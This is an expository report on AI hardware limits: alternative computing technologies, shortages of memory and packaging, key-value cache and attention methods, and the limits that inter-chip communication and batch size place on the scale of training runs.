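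The most efficient chip in the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues is a digital chip from 2026, designed for a mix of spiking and ordinary image networks. Its developers advertise 444 trillion operations per joule, but with 8-bit numbers it reaches 63 trillion. It holds only about 130,000 weights, so a large model would need to load new ones constantly, and the efficiency figure excludes the energy for doing so.

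Spiking models are also awkward to train. A small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, but occasionally it adds or removes a whole pulse, so the gradient is little use. Developers often get around this by training on ordinary chips with a smoothed version of the threshold for firing a pulse.

### Superconducting and reversible logic

Superconducting logic represents bits as tiny voltage pulses in wires with no resistance. According to *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026), each switching operation uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, at least a thousand times less than in today's transistors, and the circuits can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz. But they typically have to be kept about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 joules, and several times more in a real refrigerator, so cooling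 cancels much of the energy saving.

Memory is the larger obstacle. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes a design for an image generator that needs very little memory. The circuit represents a number by the share of 1s in a random stream of bits. A selector that passes on stream u 30% of the time and stream w otherwise outputs a stream whose value is 0.3u + 0.7w, without any multiplier or adder.

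With programmable weights, the version that generates small pictures of clothing would still need about 75 million superconducting switches. One superconducting neural chip that has been built had about 100,000. Storing a single bit takes 12 to 16 switches, so holding a large language model in this kind of memory is not currently feasible.

Reversible computing avoids the heat from discarding information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output doesn't always show which pair it received. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards, which lets the circuit recover the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat. But the charge has to move slowly. Taking ten times as long over each step cuts its heat to about a tenth, but a developer would then need ten times as many circuits to keep the same speed, so the shortage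 would be of chips instead of electricity.

*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2013 measurement in which a related kind of superconducting circuit lost only 10⁻²⁰ joules. The measurement was of a single component, which is far simpler than a neural network. Takahashi and Hayashi also show that such figures can mislead if they leave out the energy needed to clear memory for reuse. Copying data into blank memory can take almost no energy, but clearing it does take energy, and a fair comparison has to include that.

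### Computing with noise

Berkeley Lab explains that ordinary transistors and gates operate at energies thousands of times larger than the random fluctuations caused by heat, so that the fluctuations don't cause errors. Thermodynamic computers instead use these fluctuations to do part of the calculation. This suits image generators, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture.

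The start-up Extropic has designed a machine of this kind, which Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe. It is a grid of circuits that flicker at random between two states, +1 and −1. The probability that a circuit takes the value +1 is

P = σ(2β(ΣJx + h))

Here x is the state of each neighboring circuit, J is the strength of the connection to it, h is the circuit's own bias, β sets how strongly these influences outweigh chance, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. After many rounds of updates, the grid produces patterns that training has made likely. When the likely patterns are very different, a single grid can get stuck on one of them. Extropic therefore uses a chain of grids, each removing some of the noise from the picture.

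Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that eight grids of 70 by 70 circuits would use about 20 billionths of a joule per image, 10,000 times less than a GPU needs for pictures of similar quality. This assumes 250 rounds of updates per image and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time a circuit updates. In their study, published in *npj Unconventional Computing* in 2026, they took hardware measurements only of the circuit that produces random bits. They modelled the remaining energy costs and simulated the grids on GPUs, using black-and-white pictures of clothing. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) wrongly says that fabricated hardware has achieved the 10,000-fold saving.

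For small color pictures, the researchers added a conventional neural network, and the estimated saving over a fully conventional system fell to about tenfold. The grids are also hard to scale up because adding circuits without adding connections sometimes made the pictures worse, and long-distance connections take a lot of wiring.

Another start-up, Normal Computing, has built working machines. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes its first prototype, with eight cells on a circuit board. Natural noise was too weak to drive it, so the team added artificial noise, which itself used energy. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), Coles writes for the company that its newer chip, CN101, has generated handwritten digits, and that six of the chips together have generated small color pictures. He reports that running all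 the layers at once cut processing cycles 62-fold, but doesn't say how much energy was used. Outside experts hadn't yet assessed the chip when Quanta Magazine covered it in July 2026 in *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*.

The largest claims for thermodynamic computers come from calculations and simulations, not working hardware. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates an energy advantage of more than 10 million-fold for recognising digits, and Quanta Magazine reports a rough estimate of a 100 billion-fold advantage, based on a simulation. Stephen Whitelam, the physicist who ran that simulation, told the magazine that designs so far are only as capable as small neural networks of around 1990. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Coles and Perarnau-Llobet, 2026) treats the energy advantage as a hypothesis and derives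 limits on how far a machine can reduce energy use, running time and error together.

### Are today's models tied to today's chips?

None of the machines described here has trained a language model, and most of the recent ones have only run small image networks or exist only as designs:

| Machine | Largest network | What the machine itself did | Energy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron flash chip | 11 million weights | inference, partly in software | measured for the multiplications |
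| Photonic image network | about 250,000 multiplications per image | inference and some training | estimated from a parts list |
| Superconducting image generator | small pictures | nothing yet | circuit design only |
| Extropic's grids | about 50,000 circuits | nothing yet, simulated on GPUs | one circuit measured |
| Normal Computing's CN101 | small color pictures on six chips | inference | none reported by Coles |

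People who expect gains of several orders of magnitude often point to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one Rubin chip draws. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, makes this comparison with nature. Jelinčič and colleagues add that language models were designed for GPUs, whose original purpose was graphics. If other hardware had been popular, researchers might have developed different, more efficient kinds of AI. Testing a new machine on today's models could therefore underestimate it.

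The same history is the main argument against new hardware. A new machine has to run models designed for conventional chips, or it needs a new kind of model that works equally well. Such a model is hard to develop at full scale before the hardware exists, and few investors will pay for the hardware before someone has shown that the model works. Coles learned this lesson in quantum computing, where he says researchers built the machines first and then looked for uses. His company now builds for models people already run, and currently focuses on language model inference.

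New machines also have to compete with conventional chips that keep improving. If leading chips continue to become 1.4 times as efficient each year, a tenfold advantage over today's chips disappears in seven years. That pace may slow as the savings from smaller number formats run out, which would give alternatives more time.

The case against replacing GPUs seems strong for training, which needs precise arithmetic and constantly changing weights. It is weaker for inference, where the weights are fixed and developers already use some specialised chips. A more efficient inference machine would also free electricity for training. If inference takes 70% of a developer's electricity, cutting that tenfold would leave 93% for training instead of 30%. Training runs could then grow about threefold on the same supply, provided the developer also had enough training chips. This would require a tenfold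 saving across the whole machine, which no one has shown yet.

### A test that would settle the argument

To test a new machine on inference, its developer could run an existing open model with around 8 billion parameters and measure all the electricity the system uses, including for lasers, converters, memory and cooling. The baseline should be a current GPU that uses 4-bit numbers, serves many users at once, and gives equally good answers at the same speed. A tenfold saving would be strong evidence for the new machine. A saving of less than threefold would probably be too little, because conventional chips could catch up in about three years.

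A test of training would have to start from random parameters and include models of several sizes, up to at least a billion parameters. The new machine would need to match a GPU's loss on ordinary text using a tenth of the energy, with no sign that its advantage shrinks as the models grow. Its developers could use any kind of model, so the test would also show whether algorithms designed for other hardware can compete with those designed for GPUs.

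## Why are memory and other chip components short?

Today's large models run almost entirely on conventional accelerators, whose most important parts come from four manufacturers. These parts have been scarce since 2023. Packaging was the scarcest until early 2025, and memory has been since. More factories would end most of the shortage, but memory has also become harder to improve, and solving that problem requires research.

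### The parts of an AI chip

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 contains one or more logic dies, pieces of silicon whose circuits do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, on round silicon wafers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic and holds the model's weights. Like the main memory of an ordinary computer, it is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), but it stacks up to 16 dies, with wires running vertically through the stack. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of the newest generation, HBM4, which delivers 1.6 to 2 terabytes per second, with an ordinary server memory module, which delivers about 0.05. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities.

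An ordinary circuit board doesn't have room for that many wires between memory and logic. TSMC therefore mounts the memory and logic chips side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, a form of packaging it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

### How the shortage moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of chip components goes into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%.

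Memory became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. Newer chips carry more HBM, and Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. New American export controls shut out Chinese buyers at about the same time, but the four designers soon used whatever supply this freed. In the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the HBM in the world.

Epoch AI also estimates what each component contributes to the cost of these chips. The ranges in brackets run between the extreme cases, in which one component's cost is at one end of its uncertainty range and all the others are at the opposite end.

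| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (42% to 62%) | 63% (54% to 73%) |
| Packaging | 19% (12% to 27%) | 15% (9% to 22%) |
| Logic | 14% (10% to 20%) | 13% (9% to 19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11% to 21%) | 10% (7% to 12%) |

The four companies together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Part of the increase came from higher prices. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while the price of ordinary DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

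Logic has been easier to get because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid those buyers instead of waiting for a new factory.

That won't work for much longer. If the total computing power of AI chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and each year's new chips are 1.44 times as fast as the last, AI will need about 1.7 times as many wafers each year as the year before. It used 11% of capacity in 2025, so at that rate it would need half of today's capacity by 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, which pushes that date back, but Nvidia's Rubin chips are moving AI demand onto the newer 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

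### Prices and relief dates in late 2026

Memory makers' profits show how far prices have risen. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of about 80%. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that graphics processor prices have soared as DRAM supply has tightened.

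Samsung expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian trade report on the company's third-quarter results. SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030. Samsung has already sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, and it expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

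Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites analysts who expect HBM supply to meet about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. He also reports that output would have to grow 12% a year to close the gap but will probably grow only 7.5%. These rates presumably refer to all memory, since the difference between them is far too small to explain a 40% shortfall.

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, so their forecasts aren't neutral. The contracts are better evidence. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Samsung has them for 60% to 70% of its capacity.

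Investors are less sure that demand will last. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that they were starting to worry about oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

A shortage through 2027 therefore looks very likely. Whether it lasts until 2030 depends mostly on whether AI companies keep increasing their spending.

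### Why generating text depends on memory speed

A logic die can store only a small part of a large model, so the chip has to fetch the weights from HBM repeatedly. It can use each weight many times per fetch while reading a prompt, but it has to fetch the active weights again for every token it generates.

The figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) are enough for a worked example. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that is 16 gigabytes per token. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second from its memory, so the highest possible speed for one user is

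576 × 10¹² / (16 × 10⁹) = 36,000 tokens per second

Each token takes about 64 billion arithmetic operations (2N). The rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ per second, enough for 11 million tokens. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

No real system reaches 36,000 tokens per second. When Epoch AI compared its model with real benchmark runs, the chips reached about 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step also took a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling. That delay alone limits one user to about 200 tokens per second.

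Providers make better use of the rack by serving many users at once. A large group of users needs nearly all of Kimi's experts, so every step reads the full 500 gigabytes of weights, but all the users share that read. Providers can also keep the idle circuits busy by reading new prompts while generating other users' answers. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI estimates that a rack needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit. With that many users, each step reads only about 0.6 gigabytes of weights per user.

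Training depends less on memory speed, because it also processes many tokens for each weight it fetches. Reinforcement learning is an exception, since the model has to generate its own answers. But every training chip needs HBM, so the shortage still limits training by reducing how many chips companies can build.

### The key-value cache

For each earlier token, a model's attention layers need a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. Recalculating these at every step would be very wasteful, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. The space it takes up per token is

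bytes = 2 × layers × heads × width × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Each layer has several heads, which store separate keys and values, and the width is how many numbers are in each key or value. DeepSeek's first large model had 95 layers, with 8 of these heads per layer, a width of 128 and 2 bytes per number. That comes to about 389 kilobytes per token, though a token is only about four bytes of text. A million tokens would need 389 gigabytes, more than the memory of a B300.

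When chips serve many users at once, each read of the weights can be shared among them, but each user's cache has to be read separately because every conversation is different. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed cache of about 35 kilobytes per token. A user with 128,000 tokens of context still needs 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it for every new token. With about 110 such users, reading the caches takes as long as reading the weights.

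Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second if they ran Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Some of that 40-fold drop comes from the extra arithmetic needed to process longer prompts.

Long contexts matter more now that people use models as agents, which may work for hours and have to keep track of files, web pages and their own earlier steps. SemiAnalysis reports that such sessions strain HBM capacity, so providers move part of the cache to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. This relieves some of the strain on HBM but adds to the demand for other kinds of memory, which are also in short supply.

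### The memory wall

The arithmetic speed of chips has grown faster than the speed of their memory, and engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. According to Ma and Patterson, Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but their memory became only 17 times as fast. They expect the gap to keep growing.

Epoch AI estimates, however, that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has recently grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than computing capacity, which has grown about 3.4-fold. Memory has kept up partly because designers put more of it on each chip. Nvidia's V100 had four stacks of HBM, the H100 had five and Rubin has eight, and each stack has also become faster. In effect, the industry is getting around the memory wall by buying more HBM, its scarcest component.

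This may have helped the supply of AI services grow faster than raw computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better software probably contributed, and so did newer systems. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a benchmark of how many agents a system can support, on which Nvidia's GB300 was 20 times as fast as the H100's generation.

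Demand may be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google was growing about tenfold a year, as was the total across all providers. Many of those tokens may come from small models, so this is only a rough comparison with capacity.

### What more factories would fix

Packaging is the clearest example of a shortage that ended without a scientific discovery. TSMC already knew how to package the chips, and it expanded its capacity in about a year.

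Memory supply takes longer to expand. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, a Czech trade report, mentions a $13 billion SK Hynix plant that won't start production until 2030. Money isn't the main obstacle, since SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than half its operating profit in the third quarter alone. A plant that opens in 2030 depends on demand in the 2030s, and a memory maker that builds too much could lose a lot of money when prices fall.

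Samsung also says supply is slow to grow because the next generations of HBM, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies with more layers of wiring, so each wafer yields fewer dies and takes longer to process. Factories that switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM also make less ordinary DRAM, so the AI boom raises memory costs for phone and PC makers too. More factories would solve the shortage, but each new generation would need more of them to make the same number of stacks.

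### Why memory cells have stopped shrinking easily

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and measures how much the wire's voltage changes. The change is proportional to

C / (C + W)

where C is the capacitance of the cell and W that of the wire. If the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell, this fraction is one-fifth. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces it to one-ninth, which is harder to tell apart from noise. Makers have therefore kept the capacitance up by making the capacitors taller as they get narrower, and these tall, thin structures are now very difficult to make.

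DRAM density is growing more slowly as a result. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a single die used to quadruple every three to six years. The next quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years, which is growth of less than 15% a year.

Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, ran into a similar problem, and its makers solved it by building many layers of cells within one die. Doing the same with DRAM would be the most valuable advance in this field. HBM stacks finished dies, whereas this approach would let a factory form many layers of cells together and get more bits out of each wafer. But every DRAM cell needs a capacitor, which would have to lie on its side, and a transistor that hardly leaks. Good transistors need nearly perfect silicon crystal, which is hard to grow in many layers without defects. Memory makers are working on three-dimensional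 DRAM, but nobody mass-produces it yet.

### Taller stacks and the heat inside them

HBM makers can also put more dies in each stack. Today they usually connect the dies with small bumps of solder, which take up height and limit how many connections fit. A newer method, hybrid bonding, presses flat copper pads directly against each other. It allows thinner stacks with denser connections, and heat escapes more easily without the gaps between bumps.

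Chipmakers already use hybrid bonding in camera sensors and some processors. Memory is harder because each stack needs many bonds, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond works 99% of the time, 85% of stacks with 16 bonds are good, but if each works 97% of the time, only 61% are. Even a speck of dust can spoil a bond, so the remaining work is mostly on manufacturing. It's hard to say how much of that work counts as science.

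Putting memory directly on top of the logic would shorten the wires further. Ma and Patterson say that putting processing circuits in the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. A custom design with more connections could also increase the bandwidth.

Heat is the main obstacle. A three-dimensional chip has less surface to cool, and DRAM leaks charge faster when it's hot, so it has to be refreshed more often. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly and at a low voltage. Generating text needs little arithmetic for each byte read, so a slow processor with very fast memory could still do it well. Such a chip would be poor for training, which would benefit more from better ways to carry heat out of the stack.

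They also propose storing weights in stacks of flash, an idea that came from the company SanDisk. Their approximate figures are:

| | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 gigabytes | 512 gigabytes |
| Reading speed | 1.6 terabytes per second | 1.6 terabytes per second |
| Power | 40 watts | under 80 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
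| Smallest amount per read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Survives frequent rewriting | yes | no |

All of Kimi K2.6 would fit in one flash stack instead of eleven HBM stacks. Flash's long delay matters less for weights than for most data, because the weights needed next are predictable, at least in the layers that every token uses. The key-value cache would still have to stay in DRAM, because the chip adds to it with every token and those writes would soon wear out the flash.

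### Methods that need less memory

The quickest relief may come from software. The older method of computing attention wrote a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, to the chip's main memory. For 64,000 tokens that table has 4.1 billion entries, or 8 gigabytes at 16 bits, for every head in every layer. FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in 2022, reorders the calculations so that it works through the table in small blocks that fit on the logic die and never stores the whole table. In the original experiments it trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a popular earlier program. The result is the same apart from rounding, so quality doesn't suffer, but FlashAttention doesn't shrink the key-value cache.

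Speculative decoding reduces the number of times a chip has to read the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed for a fixed number of users, or raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold once prompts are included. The large model replaces any token it rejects with its own, so quality doesn't fall.

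Compressing the cache saves more memory, but it changes the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes several methods whose savings multiply: heads share one compact entry instead of keeping separate keys and values, several neighboring tokens are merged into one entry, and some layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer. DeepSeek also stores the resulting entries at 4-bit precision.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
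|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first large model | 389 kilobytes | 39 gigabytes |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 35 kilobytes | 3.5 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 kilobytes | 0.36 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kilobytes | 0.09 gigabytes |

(The DeepSeek-V4 figures leave out a small cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.)

DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality from 4-bit storage. It kept the cache of recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to lower precision. V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash on most tests, scoring 74.2% against 54.4% on one programming benchmark, but it also has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the higher scores don't show that compression didn't reduce quality.

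Sparse attention reads only part of the cache. In V4.1-Flash, a small scoring network picks the 512 stored entries most relevant to the current token, and the model reads only those and the most recent tokens. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter. The full cache still has to be stored somewhere, because a later token may need a different part of it. DeepSeek warns that the model may pick the wrong entries in situations the company hasn't tested.

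Linear attention goes further and replaces the cache with a running summary of fixed size. In a typical design, each head might keep a table of 128 by 128 numbers, which takes up as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Memory use stays the same however long the text is. But the summary can't preserve every detail of a million tokens, so these models tend to have trouble recalling an exact name or number from far back. Developers often compromise by keeping full attention in some layers. If they keep it in one layer in four, the cache shrinks by about three-quarters.

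The most capable closed models may already use something like this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a September 2026 finding that the wait for the first token grows with the square of prompt length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. Response times alone can't show which method Anthropic uses.

Such savings may not reduce the demand for memory by much, because developers tend to use them for longer contexts. DeepSeek's first large model could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so its cache took at most 1.6 gigabytes per user. V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less memory per token, but it accepts a million tokens, so a full cache still takes 0.9 gigabytes.

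## Does communication between chips limit the size of a training run?

Exchanging results between chips at every gradient step adds little time to today's training runs, but it adds more as runs grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that a three-month run would start to waste much of its computing power at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and could not get much past 2 × 10³¹ FLOP however many chips it used. Both estimates depend heavily on how large a batch can usefully be, which is still poorly understood.

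### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a full copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients for every parameter | once per gradient step |
| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | each token's intermediate results | whenever a token moves on to another chip's layers |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of the matrices within each layer | partial sums | after every one or two matrix multiplications |
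| Expert parallelism | some of the experts in a sparse model | each token's intermediate results | at every layer with experts |

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained as 64 copies, each split into 8 groups of layers, with 8 chips sharing the matrices in each group, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining methods reduces traffic because the number of chips is the product of these three numbers, while the traffic from each method grows only with its own number.

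Pipelines also leave chips idle, because the later stages must wait for the earlier ones to finish. To reduce the wait, developers split each batch into small pieces and send them through one after another. With S stages and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for a fraction (S − 1)/(S − 1 + m) of the time, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 pieces. Newer schedules fill the gaps with work that isn't needed immediately, and can in principle remove the idle time.

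Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers usually keep it within a server, where the links are fastest.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long the first bit takes to arrive. On a link between servers with a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second and a latency of 5 microseconds, a gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds to send, nearly all of it because of limited bandwidth. A kilobyte takes 5.02 microseconds, nearly all of it latency, so doubling the bandwidth would hardly help.

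Neither matters much at the scale of GPT-4. With batches of 4 million tokens, the earlier example of 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens would take 2 million steps, or about 4 seconds per step over three months. To average the gradients, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. If 512 chips hold each copy and share this traffic, the transfer takes about 0.06 seconds, less than 2% of the step.

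A larger run needs more steps, unless the batch grows as fast as the data. To finish in the same three months, it has to complete each step faster.

### The latency wall

The number of steps is D/B, where D is the number of training tokens and B the batch size in tokens. In every step the data goes forward and then backward through all L layers, in order. The study counts two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and each takes at least some minimum time t, however many chips share it. The training time T therefore has to satisfy

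T ≥ (D/B) × 4L × t

Epoch AI's estimate assumes 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds. About half of that delay is the shortest time an Nvidia A100 took to finish a matrix multiplication in the researchers' tests, and the rest is an allowance for network delay. Each step then takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run can fit at most 1.8 billion such steps, which process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, using roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

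The wall limits the number of tokens, so models trained on many tokens per parameter hit it sooner, just as they run out of text sooner. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives a limit of only 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, not far above what electricity was expected to allow by 2030. To go further at that ratio, a developer would need larger batches, fewer layers or shorter delays.

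Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030 reached a similar ceiling from quite different inputs. One of its calculations assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a nine-month run, which raise the ceiling, but also about 120 microseconds of delay per layer and a much deeper model (around 850 layers, by the formula above), which lower it. The result was 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because errors in the inputs can easily cancel or add up. Training compute at the wall grows with the square of B/L, so a tenfold error in either quantity changes it a hundredfold.

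### Where efficiency starts to fall

Chips start to spend time waiting for data long before communication puts a hard limit on the size of a training run. Spreading a calculation over more chips gives each one a smaller piece, and the arithmetic each chip does shrinks faster than the data it has to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the matrices on each chip should measure at least about 900 by 900 to keep an H100 busy at 8-bit precision.

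One study simulated many ways of dividing a three-month training run among chips and looked for the size at which the chips fell below 80% of the efficiency of a single chip working alone. It assumed servers of eight Nvidia chips, with fast NVLink connections inside each server and slower InfiniBand connections between servers. The limit for dense models was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with V100 chips, 3 × 10²⁸ with A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ with H100s. The H100 did worse than the older A100 because its arithmetic had sped up more than its connections.

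Past this point, adding chips still helps, but less. When bandwidth is the limit, efficiency is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. A developer willing to pay for the extra chips could still scale up the training run.

Better networks would raise the limit, especially when they improve both bandwidth and latency:

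| H100 chips with | Efficient up to, dense models |
|---|---|
| the original network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| all delays cut tenfold | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| every chip linked at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The researchers think delays could be cut at most about tenfold without a very different technology, because a message between chips would then take only several times as long as reading from a chip's own memory.

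Newer systems have already moved part of the way down this table. Nvidia now links 72 chips in a rack through NVLink, instead of eight in a server. Each Rubin chip also has four times the H100's NVLink bandwidth, which matches the growth in 16-bit arithmetic but not the faster growth at 8 bits. If link bandwidth grew exactly as fast as arithmetic, the larger groups should put the limit between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This range is a rough inference from the 2024 simulations, which assumed that chips never fail.

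If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run would go from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁸ around the end of 2027, so the original limit was close enough to matter this decade. The higher limits may matter less than money, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Optical links

Fast signals in copper wires become too weak after a few metres, which is one reason the fastest connections stay within a rack. Light in glass fibre travels much further with little loss. Data centres already use fibre between racks, but they usually convert between electrical signals and light in plug-in modules at the edge of a network switch. Driving the electrical signal between the switch chip and these modules takes a lot of power.

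Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the chip. When Nvidia announced switches of this kind in 2025, it said the converter for a connection of 1.6 terabits per second uses 9 watts, compared with 30 watts for a plug-in module. That is a drop from 19 picojoules per bit to about 6, and 6 is roughly what a chip uses to read a bit from external memory. These are Nvidia's own figures, and they cover only the converters, not a whole network.

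Companies are introducing the technology in switches first. Building it into the AI chip's package is harder, because a failed laser or fibre connection could disable an expensive processor. Manufacturing yield and reliability are probably bigger obstacles than any gap in scientific knowledge.

Optical links could bring larger groups of chips closer to the NVLink-everywhere case in the table, but would help much less with latency. Light takes about half a microsecond to cover 100 metres of fibre, so most of the 9 microseconds comes from the chips and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that an operation across 16 servers on a standard tree-shaped network takes about 50 microseconds, because messages pass through several levels of switches. Connecting the servers directly would avoid much of this delay but require far more cables.

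### How large can a batch be?

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 for the progress a model makes in one step:

progress = P / (1 + B₀/B)

P is the progress from an infinitely large batch and B₀ is the critical batch size. At B = B₀, the model makes half as much progress as P. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91%, so ten times the computation gives only 1.8 times the progress. Well below B₀, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps and wastes very little computation.

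The critical batch size should grow as a model improves, because the errors that remain are subtler and take more text to find. How fast it will grow is harder to predict.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly at different points in training and found the same trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size grew. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

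Data seems to matter far more than model size. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. It also describes an earlier experiment in which the critical size hardly changed when researchers varied the number of parameters but kept the data fixed. In that experiment, a model with 302 million parameters gave

B₀ = 22.91 × D^0.47

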